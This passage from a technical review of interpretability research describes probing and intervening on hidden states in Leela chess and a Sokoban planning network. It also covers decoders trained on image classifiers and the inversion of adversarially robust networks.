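where *h*ᵧ is the hidden vector at square *y*, *U* and *V* are learned matrices, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached only 15%.

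This control shows that the probe can't compute the move from just any encoding of the position. But a trained network might encode useful facts, such as which squares are under attack, from which the probe itself computes the move. Jenner and colleagues therefore also intervened on the hidden states.

For each puzzle they made a second position that differed in one detail, such as a missing piece. They chose details that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the vector at one square, in one layer, with the vector from the altered position. In layer 10, replacing the vector at the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third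 moves, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

A much smaller intervention also had a large effect in some puzzles. One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

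Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. They attend along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from passing on information from its landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

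These experiments followed one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compares the two lines. Cruz also extended the probes to the fifth and seventh moves. They were less accurate for later moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low but still better than with a random network. The effects varied with the pattern of moves and were strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Cruz could not say whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

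Replacing the whole vector at a square also replaces whatever else Leela stores there. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) made narrower changes in a newer version of Leela. They approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then edited single features. In one position, White could checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, and Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%. One feature, which marked squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying it to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, reduced the move's probability to 9.3%. This is a single example, but the output changed as the feature's meaning predicts.

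### Solutions that later layers override

A network can use decoded content without acting on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to Leela, using its own output layers to get move probabilities from every intermediate layer. The decoded moves progressed sensibly from greedy captures in early layers to checks and sacrifices in later ones. In a tournament between the layers, the Elo rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 2,268 for the full network.

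In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. Probes still found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the same attention weight in layer 12 again made the correct move less likely. The look-ahead still worked and influenced the output, but something else influenced the output more.

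Leela's final choice was usually a quiet move instead of a check, capture or sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe play, and tested this by shifting the hidden state so that Leela put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Making this shift at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same shift, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the gain may come from more aggressive play in general, which puzzles tend to reward. In either case, an observer who decodes the right move from a middle layer can't assume that Leela will play it.

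### A plan stored square by square

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 grid.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with three recurrent convolutional layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 channels at every square. The network learned only from rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, and small penalties for each step and for taking a box off a target. The training had no objective for predicting future positions or making the hidden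 state decodable.

The researchers trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box from it, if any, using the agent's later actions as labels. The probe reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed pushes and false alarms, of 86.4 out of 100. It predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used similar probes on their own network of the same design. They looked at single squares because what happens on a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbors, so a network can build up a plan locally. A probe given only the hidden state at one square did almost as well as one also given the hidden states at the eight squares around it. Probes given the raw board instead did far worse. The network had therefore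 computed the plan and stored each part of it at the relevant square.

Suppose a box has to go two squares down and then two squares right. The plan looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | down (box starts here) | | |
| Row 2 | down | | |
| Row 3 | right | right | target |

One grid of directions stores the whole route. The network would need at least four future boards, one for each push, to store the same plan as a series of positions.

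Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) that they could read this grid without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and identified 59 as "path channels", most of which stand for movement in a particular direction. A high value in a box-right channel at a square means a box there will be pushed right. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels hold the later move until the earlier one is done.

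The network builds a plan through the weights between these channels. Some extend a path forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with two equally good routes, and it settled on one within a few steps. When they removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

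In the earlier paper, the researchers tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best, because they could not find a value attached to each plan. But the path channels contain competing routes and a way to choose between them, which is at least close to search. The network had no separate value for each route because the choice depends largely on which route connects first and most strongly.

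### Steering the agent

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the decoded plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They then edited the hidden state to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent toward the long one, by adding the corresponding vectors that their probes had learned. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when they added random vectors of similar size. In levels where a box could take either route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

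Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels, using the smallest edit that would change what the probe decodes. For a hidden state *h* and a probe with weights *p*, the edited state is

$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\;\alpha-p\cdot h)$$

This intervention raises the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen value α and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero. The Game of Life experiment lacked this kind of test.

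The edit changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures occurred when the new direction would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers counted any case where the edit could produce at least one alternative direction without an obvious trap. A similar probe predicted the agent's own movements fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3, but editing along the probe's directions rarely worked.

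The path channels gave the researchers a second way to make these edits, and they compared the two using the more generous count:

| Edited content | Through the probe | Through the path channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movements | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Agent movements | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The difference is large for the agent but within the margin of error for boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. They had chosen the probes' settings by how well the probes predicted, whereas *Pretty Linear Liars* found it safer to choose by how well edits worked. A researcher who had only the agent probe might have concluded that the network hardly uses its plan for the agent's movements. Even 53.2% probably understates the use, because the channels tested matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included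 cases where it was.

Erasing the plan also damages play. At each step, the researchers cleared what the path channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Clearing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

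The decoded plan also became longer and more accurate when the researchers showed the network the starting board several times before letting it move, and the agent solved more levels. Without this extra time, the agent often walked in circles at the start of a level. Six forced pauses eliminated about 75% of this circling, which suggests that the agent had been using those early moves to finish its plan.

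### Why a board decoder can miss a plan

In both Leela and the Sokoban network, researchers found future moves stored at the squares where they would happen. If the AlphaZero-style network stores its plans the same way, the decoder that Wichers and colleagues trained could have missed them completely. It had learned to recover which piece stands on each square, and nothing in its training taught it to show, for example, that a rook will land on h4 in two moves. Such signals might occasionally have made a piece appear or disappear in the decoded board, but any other mismatch between the layers could have had the same effect.

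A discriminator loss would not help in that case, because a hidden state that contains the current position plus a few planned moves has no complete future position to recover. The plans in Leela and the Sokoban network are quite concrete. A board decoder can fail even on a plan made of exact moves, not just on one as broad as an attack on the king's side, because a list of moves is not a board position.

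The successful probes had an advantage over the board decoder because they were trained on labels for the future. These labels came from puzzles with known solutions in chess and from the agent's later behavior in Sokoban. Researchers can record later behavior for any agent, even when nobody knows the best plan, but it provides labels only for the moves the agent went on to make. Wichers and colleagues wanted to see every position the network considers, including those it rejects, and there is usually no record of rejected moves to train on. Cruz got around this only by selecting puzzles with two good lines.

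None of these studies used both kinds of decoder on the same network, so the explanation remains untested. An AlphaZero-style network also keeps the layout of the board in its hidden layers, so researchers could easily test the explanation by training a probe to predict the network's next few moves from the vector at each square. If that probe failed too, the evidence against look-ahead in the network would be much stronger than it is with the board decoder's failure alone.

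## Image classifiers trained to reconstruct their input

A decoder for an image classifier has an obvious target, the image the classifier received, so researchers can check every decoded image against it. In a chess network, nobody knew which future positions a decoder should find. But a classifier doesn't need most of what is in an image. For example, it can recognize a handbag without keeping the pattern on the fabric, but a reconstruction loss penalizes it for dropping the pattern.

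### Mirrored decoders on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues developed their joint objective in 2016 to improve VGGNet, a 16-layer convolutional network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. A year earlier, *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* had combined classification with reconstruction on MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues believed they were the first to show a gain on a collection as large as ImageNet.

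VGGNet has five blocks of convolutional layers, each ending in max-pooling, followed by a few layers that classify the image. The decoder takes the output of the fifth block and passes it through mirror images of the blocks in reverse order. Where the encoder pools, the decoder "unpools" by expanding each number into a patch otherwise filled with zeros. Max-pooling discards the number's original position, so the decoder either puts every number in the same position within its patch (fixed switches) or uses the original position, which the encoder records and passes on (known switches).

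With the classifiers frozen, decoders with fixed switches produced blurry images from VGGNet's higher layers, while decoders with known switches recovered the shapes well. On AlexNet, an older and shallower classifier, a decoder with known switches produced almost perfect images even from the 1,000 class scores that the network outputs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these networks preserve nearly all the information in an image except the positions that pooling discards.

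The images from known switches are weak evidence for this, because the switches also describe the image. VGGNet's first pooling layer picks one of four positions in each of 112 by 112 patches, separately for 64 channels. Recording these choices takes 64 × 112 × 112 × 2 bits, or about 1.6 million, while the uncompressed image takes about 1.2 million. The choices are far from independent, so they hold less information than that, but they still give the decoder a detailed description of the image that bypasses the layer it is decoding. Giving the decoder the switches from one image and the hidden layer from another would show how much each contributes. The blurrier images from fixed switches are more reliable evidence of what the layer holds.

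When they went on to train the decoder and the already trained VGGNet together, the researchers tried the reconstruction loss in several places. It can apply only to the final image, or to the decoder's version of every block's input:

$$U(x)=\sum_{l=0}^{4}\gamma_l\,\lVert \hat a_l-a_l\rVert^2$$

Here *a*₀ is the image, *a*ₗ is the output of block *l*, *âₗ* is the decoder's reconstruction of it, and the weights γₗ keep the terms comparable in size. In a third version, each block has its own small decoder, which recovers the block's input from its output. These are the error rates for the network's top guess, in percent, with the difference between the two added in the last column:

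| Reconstruction loss | Switches | Training images | New images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 17.43 | 29.05 | 11.62 |
| final image | fixed | 15.36 | 27.70 | 12.34 |
| final image | known | 15.10 | 27.60 | 12.50 |
| all blocks | fixed | 15.64 | 27.54 | 11.90 |
| all blocks | known | 15.67 | 27.39 | 11.72 |
| separate decoders | fixed | 16.20 | 27.60 | 11.40 |
| separate decoders | known | 15.42 | 27.53 | 12.11 |

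All six versions were more accurate than the original network, the best by 1.66 percentage points. Training VGGNet further without a decoder made no significant difference, so the gain did not come from the extra training. The six versions were within 0.31 points of each other. Known switches hardly affected accuracy, although they matter a lot for how the images look.

The networks did better on new images because they had learned the training images better. Regularization, a common explanation for gains from an auxiliary loss, means keeping a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. It should narrow the gap in performance between training images and new ones, but the gap widened slightly in five of the six versions. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the reconstruction loss mainly helped training find a better solution. They had expected this because the signal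 from the labels can fade before it reaches a deep network's lower layers, and a reconstruction loss gives those layers their own signal.

Deep networks now have other ways to keep signals from fading. Batch normalization rescales a layer's numbers during training, and residual connections let signals skip layers. VGGNet had neither, so a modern network might gain less from a decoder. Reconstruction has since become more important as a way to train networks before they see any labels. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, and researchers then usually discard the decoder and train the encoder to classify. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) reports that such networks reach about 84% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74% for the best network that Zhang and colleagues trained. Without this further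 training of the encoder, masked autoencoders reach about 70%.

### A theorem for linear networks

Le and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect a benefit from reconstruction. They studied supervised autoencoders, which predict both the answer and the input from the same hidden layer, and proved that linear ones are uniformly stable. This means that replacing one training example can change the trained network's loss on any input by at most a small amount β:

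$$\sup_{x,y}\big|L(w_S;x,y)-L(w_{S'};x,y)\big|\le\beta$$

*S* and *S*′ are training sets that differ in one example, and *w*ₛ and *w*ₛ′ are the weights learned from them. β shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of training examples. A standard theorem then bounds the gap between the training error and the expected error on new examples, and this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*t*.

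The simplest argument of this kind relies on the curvature of the training objective. Suppose the objective curves upward with strength at least *c* in every direction, and each example contributes at most σ/*t* to the slope. Replacing one example then changes the slope by at most 2σ/*t*, which moves the minimum by at most 2σ/(*ct*). If the objective is flat in some direction, the same small change in slope can move the minimum a long way. A reconstruction loss can add curvature in directions where the task loss has none.

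*Target-Embedding Autoencoders for Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) proves a related theorem for autoencoders that reconstruct the answer instead of the input. The theorem requires that neither loss change too fast as the prediction changes, and that the reconstruction loss be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Squared error satisfies both conditions if the data and the predictions stay within a bounded range. The paper also notes that a penalty on large weights can give a similar bound, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer reconstruction.

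The proof by Le and colleagues assumes a linear network. A deep nonlinear network's objective has many minima, and changing one example could lead training to a different one. The evidence for such networks is experimental. Le and colleagues compared supervised autoencoders with ordinary networks across a range of sizes and activation functions, and found that reconstruction never hurt performance and sometimes improved it considerably. A reviewer noted that the benefit was clearest in networks with extra capacity, which was used for reconstruction instead of overfitting.

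A network can also be perfectly stable without learning its training examples well, for instance by giving the same answer to every input. The theorem is about the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. In VGGNet that gap mostly did not shrink, so the theorem can't explain the improvement there.

### One decoder for every layer

Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, wanted to connect networks the way programmers connect pieces of software. One image classifier can't normally use another's hidden layer, but it can use an image decoded from that layer. Their decodable network is an eight-layer classifier with a single decoder *g* that turns the output *h*ₗ of any layer into an image. Apart from constants, training minimizes

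$$-\log p(y\mid x)+\frac{\lambda}{8}\sum_{l=1}^{8}\lVert x-g(h_l)\rVert^2$$

with λ set to 10. Because the layers share a decoder, they all have to use codes that it can read. But the decoder is a deep convolutional network, so those codes need not be simple.

Wu and colleagues used the decoded images mainly to estimate when the classifier might be wrong. They fed a decoded image back into the classifier, decoded one of the resulting layers, and repeated this up to eight times. They trained this recursive version to give the correct label and recover the original image at every pass. With eight layers to choose from each time, there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible paths. They sampled 30 paths and measured how much the answers disagreed.

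A misclassified image should produce more disagreement than a correctly classified one. When one of each was picked at random, this was true about 87% of the time for MNIST digits, compared with 53% for an ensemble of separately trained networks. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the figures were 69% and 61%. A method that randomly switches off parts of the network did slightly better on MNIST, at 88%, but its classification accuracy was nearly six points below the standard network's.

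Decodability itself had little effect on accuracy, shown here in percent:

| Data | Standard network | Decodable | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.1 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 87.7 | 88.8 | 88.1 |
| CelebA faces | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Spoken digits | 94.5 | 93.8 | 93.4 |
| Spoken commands | 42.4 | 41.4 | 41.2 |

Accuracy rose slightly on two of the image sets and fell by about a percentage point on speech. The larger drawback was that training took about six times as long on average. One pass through the MNIST training images, for example, took 80.5 seconds instead of 13.6.

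Wu and colleagues also used the decoder to keep information out of the hidden layers. They trained a network to recognize beards while ignoring baldness by penalizing it whenever a separate classifier could detect baldness in the decoded images. The network might have learned to fool that classifier while still storing the information, so they checked with a linear probe on the last hidden layer. The probe's F1 score for baldness was 0.11, compared with 0.37 for a recursive network without the penalty, so penalizing the decoded images had reduced what a linear probe could read about baldness from that layer. The network's F1 score for beards rose from 0.33 to 0.46 among bald people and from 0.48 to 0.50 among everyone else.

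In images decoded from later layers, logos and patterns disappear and clothes begin to look like typical examples of their category. When the network wrongly classifies a man as not wearing a hat, the hat fades into the background. These images are not necessarily a record of the classifier's reasoning. Wu and colleagues warn that the reconstruction loss doesn't require the classifier to give a decoded image the same answer as the original, so an image can look right to a person and still produce a completely different output. The recursive version reduces this problem by training on the labels of decoded images, though the classifier can give two images the same label for different reasons.

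### How much reconstruction makes an image readable

A network can also be built so that its classification depends on the decoded image. *Task-relevant Representation Learning for Networked Robotic Perception* (Nakanoya, Chinchali and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system for robots with slow wireless links. An encoder on the robot compresses a camera image to a few numbers, a decoder on a server turns them back into an image, and a frozen classifier labels that image. Training uses the joint objective but adjusts only the encoder and decoder.

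Nakanoya and colleagues compressed each MNIST digit to four numbers. When they gave the reconstruction loss a weight of λ = 0.01, the decoded digits were blurry but readable and resembled the originals. With λ = 0, they were unreadable. The classifier did well in both cases. With a reconstruction loss, the system needed only three numbers per image to match the classifier's error rate on the original images, while an ordinary autoencoder could not match it even with 32. Across their experiments, λ = 0 gave the lowest task loss for the smallest codes, but adding a reconstruction loss required only slightly larger codes.

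A linear example shows why such a small weight can be enough. Suppose the task is to add two numbers, and the encoder sends only their sum, so the input (3, 5) becomes 8. The decoder could return (4, 4), (8, 0) or (108, −100), and the task network would get the right answer from any of them. With λ = 0, these outputs all have the same loss. Any positive λ favors (4, 4), provided the two inputs are independent and vary equally around zero, because an even split is then the best guess on average. The reconstruction loss therefore makes the output resemble the input without making the task network less accurate.

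Nakanoya and colleagues proved a general version for the case without a reconstruction loss. A task that multiplies the input by a matrix of rank *r* can be performed perfectly with *r* numbers but no fewer. Recovering every possible input perfectly takes as many numbers as the input has. A small λ therefore can't restore what the encoder has dropped, and (4, 4) is still the wrong input.

Because the classifier receives only the decoded image, its answer must depend on something in that image. But the unreadable digits show that the classifier can recognize patterns that people can't. Similar patterns in a readable digit could influence the answer without anyone noticing. Adversarial-example training is meant to reduce this weakness.

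### Features for pixels and features for recognition

Balestriero and LeCun argue that pixel reconstruction and recognition favor different features. They ranked the directions of variation in a set of images by their share of the total variation in pixel values. In photographs, the top directions mostly describe broad areas of light and color. An autoencoder trained on squared error learns these first, because they reduce its loss the most.

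The next experiment used classifiers trained on filtered images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. A classifier trained on only the top directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy. One trained on only the bottom directions, which account for 20%, reached 55%. The two sets overlap slightly, but the directions that matter most for reconstruction are clearly not the ones that matter most for recognition.

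They also analyzed the joint objective for linear networks. At λ = 0, the best encoder is the one that ordinary least squares would choose for the task. As λ grows, the best encoder approaches the directions in which the images vary most. Suppose an input has two independent parts, a background with variance 100 and an edge with variance 1, and the task is to report the edge. With one hidden unit, storing the edge gives a loss of 100λ because the background can't be reconstructed, while storing the background gives a loss of 1 + λ. The best encoder therefore switches from the edge to the background once λ exceeds 1/99, or about 0.01. In the XOR example, where all the bits had the same variance, the switch came at λ = 1. With a second hidden unit, the network can store both parts and doesn't have to choose between them.

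Spare capacity also helps explain why VGGNet's accuracy did not fall, since its fifth block outputs about 25,000 numbers per image. The network had already been trained to recognize objects when Zhang and colleagues added the decoder. The classification loss then preserved the useful features while the reconstruction loss added others.

Balestriero and LeCun added a classification loss to an autoencoder. On images from ten ImageNet categories, this greatly improved recognition without making reconstruction worse. Networks with the same reconstruction error could have recognition accuracies from 50% to almost 90%. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a hidden layer contains the information needed for classification.

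None of this explains why accuracy rose in VGGNet. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that the decoder improved the training of the lower layers, is still the most likely. The two losses may also favor the same features on simpler images. Balestriero and LeCun measured close agreement between the losses for images without backgrounds, and less for photographs with more detail or more categories. Wu and colleagues saw gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not on CelebA, which fits this pattern, although three datasets are too few to establish it.

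Changing the reconstruction task can also make the learned features more useful for recognition. In linear networks, Balestriero and LeCun found that masking parts of the image often did this, depending on the dataset and the size of the masked patches. They proved that adding random Gaussian noise has no such effect.

### A decoder for a frozen classifier

To examine an existing classifier, researchers freeze it and train only a decoder, but a detail missing from the reconstruction could have been lost by either one. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) addresses this problem with a method called ClaDec. The method also trains an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder learns to preserve the image instead of classifying it, and compares both reconstructions with the original. If only the classifier's reconstruction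 lacks a detail, the classifier probably discarded it. If both lack it, the architecture may be unable to preserve or redraw it.

In one set of handbags, both networks' reconstructions lost the fine texture. The ordinary autoencoder's kept the shades of gray, while the classifier's lost them and showed more typical handbag shapes. Schneider and Vlachos concluded that the classifier ignores the exact shade. They also traced mistakes from layer to layer. The classifier's reconstruction of one misclassified sandal already looked like a sneaker three layers from the output, while the autoencoder's still looked like a sandal.

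The comparison is imperfect because the two decoders receive different codes. The classifier might still preserve and use the shade of gray even if its decoder can't recover it.

In the longer version of the study, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) tested whether the reconstructions preserve what matters for classification by training new classifiers separately on the original classifier's reconstructions and on the autoencoder's. On CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs, reconstructions from the second-to-last stage of a residual network gave 60% accuracy, compared with 53% for the autoencoder's, even though the autoencoder's were much closer to the originals. At the last layer, the autoencoder's reconstructions did better, with 51% against 39%. On Fashion-MNIST, the autoencoder's were also slightly ahead at the last layer, whereas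 in the earlier paper, which used a different network, the classifier's had led by six points. The results evidently depend on the layer and on how the networks were trained.

Training a classifier can make its hidden layer harder to decode. With random weights, a classifier for Fashion-MNIST had a reconstruction loss of 5.4. The loss rose to 6.6 after four rounds of training and was 6.1 after 64, while accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Random weights preserve a general mixture of the input, and training replaces some of it with features for telling clothes apart. This fits Balestriero and LeCun's argument, and it means that a recognizable reconstruction doesn't show that the classifier has learned anything.

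Schneider and Vlachos also wanted reconstructions that reflect the classifier more strongly, even if they look less like the original images. They gave the decoder a second loss, which sends the decoded image *x̂* back through the frozen classifier *C* and compares the result with the correct label *y*:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\,L\big(C(\hat x),y\big)$$

At α = 0, the decoder only tries to recover the image. At α = 1, it only tries to produce something that the classifier labels correctly. The researchers measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST with two types of classifier, again training new classifiers on the reconstructions:

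| α | VGG: reconstruction loss | VGG: accuracy of new classifier | ResNet: reconstruction loss | ResNet: accuracy of new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% | 12.2 | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% | 13.3 | 90.9% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% | 34.5 | 91.1% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% | 416.5 | 91.2% |

Raising α from 0 to 0.9 increased the reconstruction loss by only about 10% and achieved most of the gain in accuracy. Above 0.9, the reconstructed images became much less like the originals while accuracy barely improved, and at α = 1 people could not recognize them.

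Schneider and Vlachos interpret the higher accuracy as greater faithfulness to the classifier, but the added loss rewards reconstructions that the classifier labels correctly, even when it got the original image wrong. If the classifier mistook a sandal for a sneaker, a higher α pushes the decoder to draw something that it classifies as a sandal, which hides the mistake. The decoder can also mark the category with patterns that mean nothing to people, as the results at α = 1 show. Using the classifier's answer to the original image instead of the correct label would reward the decoder for preserving mistakes too, but it would not prevent the decoder from using unreadable patterns.

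## Image classifiers trained on adversarial examples

The decoded images that Schneider and Vlachos obtained at α = 1 produced the intended classifier output but were meaningless to people, because ordinary classifiers respond to patterns that people can't see. Training on adversarial examples removes much of this response. It uses no decoder or reconstruction loss, but it makes a network's hidden layers easier to turn back into images. These "robust" networks usually classify ordinary images less accurately than standard ones, and researchers still don't agree on why their layers are easier to decode.

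### How the training changes what a network relies on

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on adversarial examples. They followed the method of Mądry and colleagues, making a small random change to each image, then taking seven steps of length 0.5 while limiting the total change to a length of 3. Length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 of these values, each between 0 and 1, so a change of length 3 typically alters each value by less than 0.01. The seven steps make each update take roughly eight times as much computation.

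Adversarial training could make a hidden layer easier to invert, as a small example shows. Suppose a network tells dogs from cats using a visible outline of strength *a* and a faint texture of strength *b*. In pictures of dogs, *a* is about 1 and *b* about 0.01, and in pictures of cats they are about −1 and −0.01. Both are noisy, so the network makes fewer mistakes if it combines them. It might compute a hidden unit *h* = *a* + 100*b*, which is about 2 for dogs and −2 for cats. But lowering *b* by 0.03, which nobody would notice, takes *h* from 2 to −1 and changes the answer from dog to cat. Training on images altered like this teaches the network to ignore the texture and compute something like *h* = 2*a*, from which *a* can be recovered.

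Suppose someone adjusts a picture of a cat until *h* equals 2. In the first network, the quickest way to raise *h* changes *b* a hundred times as fast as *a*. *h* reaches 2 once *b* has risen by 0.04 and *a* by 0.0004, and the picture still looks like a cat. In the second network, only the outline affects *h*, so raising *h* to 2 requires giving the picture the outline of a dog.

Engstrom and colleagues argue more generally that since very small changes to an image don't affect people, a network trained to ignore them should come to rely on features more like those people use. But the training objective only covers changes up to length 3. Only experiments can show whether the network also behaves more like a person on images further from its training data.

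### Searching for an image with the same hidden state

Engstrom and colleagues took an unrelated starting image *x*₁ and adjusted its pixels until its hidden state was as close as possible to that of a target image *x*₂:

$$x'=x_1+\arg\min_{\delta}\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

*R* gives the 2,048 numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The search uses no decoder, so it can't fill in detail that a decoder would have learned in training. The researchers considered this an advantage over earlier methods, whose results were "not fully faithful to the model" because those methods added a trained decoder or assumptions about natural images.

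The main experiments used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broader ones, such as dogs, birds and insects. With a standard network, the search could closely match the target's hidden state, but the resulting image often still looked like the starting image. With a robust network, the result resembled the target in its main features, though not in every detail. This held whether the search started from different images or from random noise.

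The hidden layers of standard networks may still contain the target's content even though the search fails to recover it. Many images have almost the same hidden state, most of them look nothing like photographs, and the search ends at one near its starting point. The task is easier for a decoder trained on photographs because it only needs to find the natural-looking image among them.

The researchers also limited how far the search could move from the starting image. With a standard network, the search could match the target's hidden state while staying near the starting image, but with a robust one, it could not come close to matching it until the limit was much larger than the changes used in training. The training therefore affects the network well beyond the range its objective covers. Even under a tight limit, some recognizable features of the target appeared. The search also recovered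 artificial patterns and images from categories absent from training.

Much of what makes the recovered image recognizable may have no effect on the network's answer. A network with nine categories computes nine weighted sums of its last hidden layer, so its answer depends on at most nine directions in that layer. The search, however, matches all 2,048 of the layer's numbers.

Later studies found the same contrast in other networks. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran the search on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Starting from plain gray, they recovered the right content from a robust version and only noise from the original. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that robust versions of CLIP's text encoder also allow text to be reconstructed more accurately. *Toward Understanding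 Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines networks trained to imitate robust ones. In that study, the search recovered clear shapes for images that the network was able to learn, but not for the rest.

### The same decoder on standard and robust networks

Engstrom and colleagues mostly judged resemblance by eye. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, measured it with trained decoders. They froze a standard classifier and a robust one with the same architecture, then trained a decoder of the same design on each. Both decoders could learn the same amount about what photographs look like, so a difference in their results should come from the hidden layers.

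Each decoder is a mirror image of its encoder. If *E* is the encoder, *h* = *E*(*x*) the hidden state of image *x*, *g* the decoder and *D* the discriminator, the decoder's full loss is

$$\lambda_1\lVert x-g(h)\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert h-E(g(h))\rVert_2^2-\lambda_3\log D(g(h))$$

The pixel loss, weighted by λ₁, compares the decoded image with the original. The feature loss, weighted by λ₂, sends the decoded image back through the encoder and compares the two hidden states. The discriminator loss, weighted by λ₃, rewards images that look real.

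The researchers scored the results in three ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$$

so a gain of 3 dB means half the squared error. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the images through the hidden layers of another trained network, and lower values are better. These are the results for AlexNet on ImageNet:

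| Decoder's losses | PSNR, standard | PSNR, robust | SSIM, standard | SSIM, robust | LPIPS, standard | LPIPS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixel | 17.56 | 19.90 | 0.454 | 0.505 | 0.624 | 0.596 |
| pixel and feature | 14.46 | 17.18 | 0.103 | 0.284 | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| pixel, feature and discriminator | 15.06 | 17.23 | 0.307 | 0.358 | 0.547 | 0.567 |

With the pixel loss alone, the decoder for the robust network had about 40% lower squared error than the decoder for the standard network. Adding the feature loss made both decoders less accurate, but structural similarity fell much further for the standard network. This fits the results of the search. If very different images can share a hidden state, matching the hidden state does little to make the decoded image look like the original.

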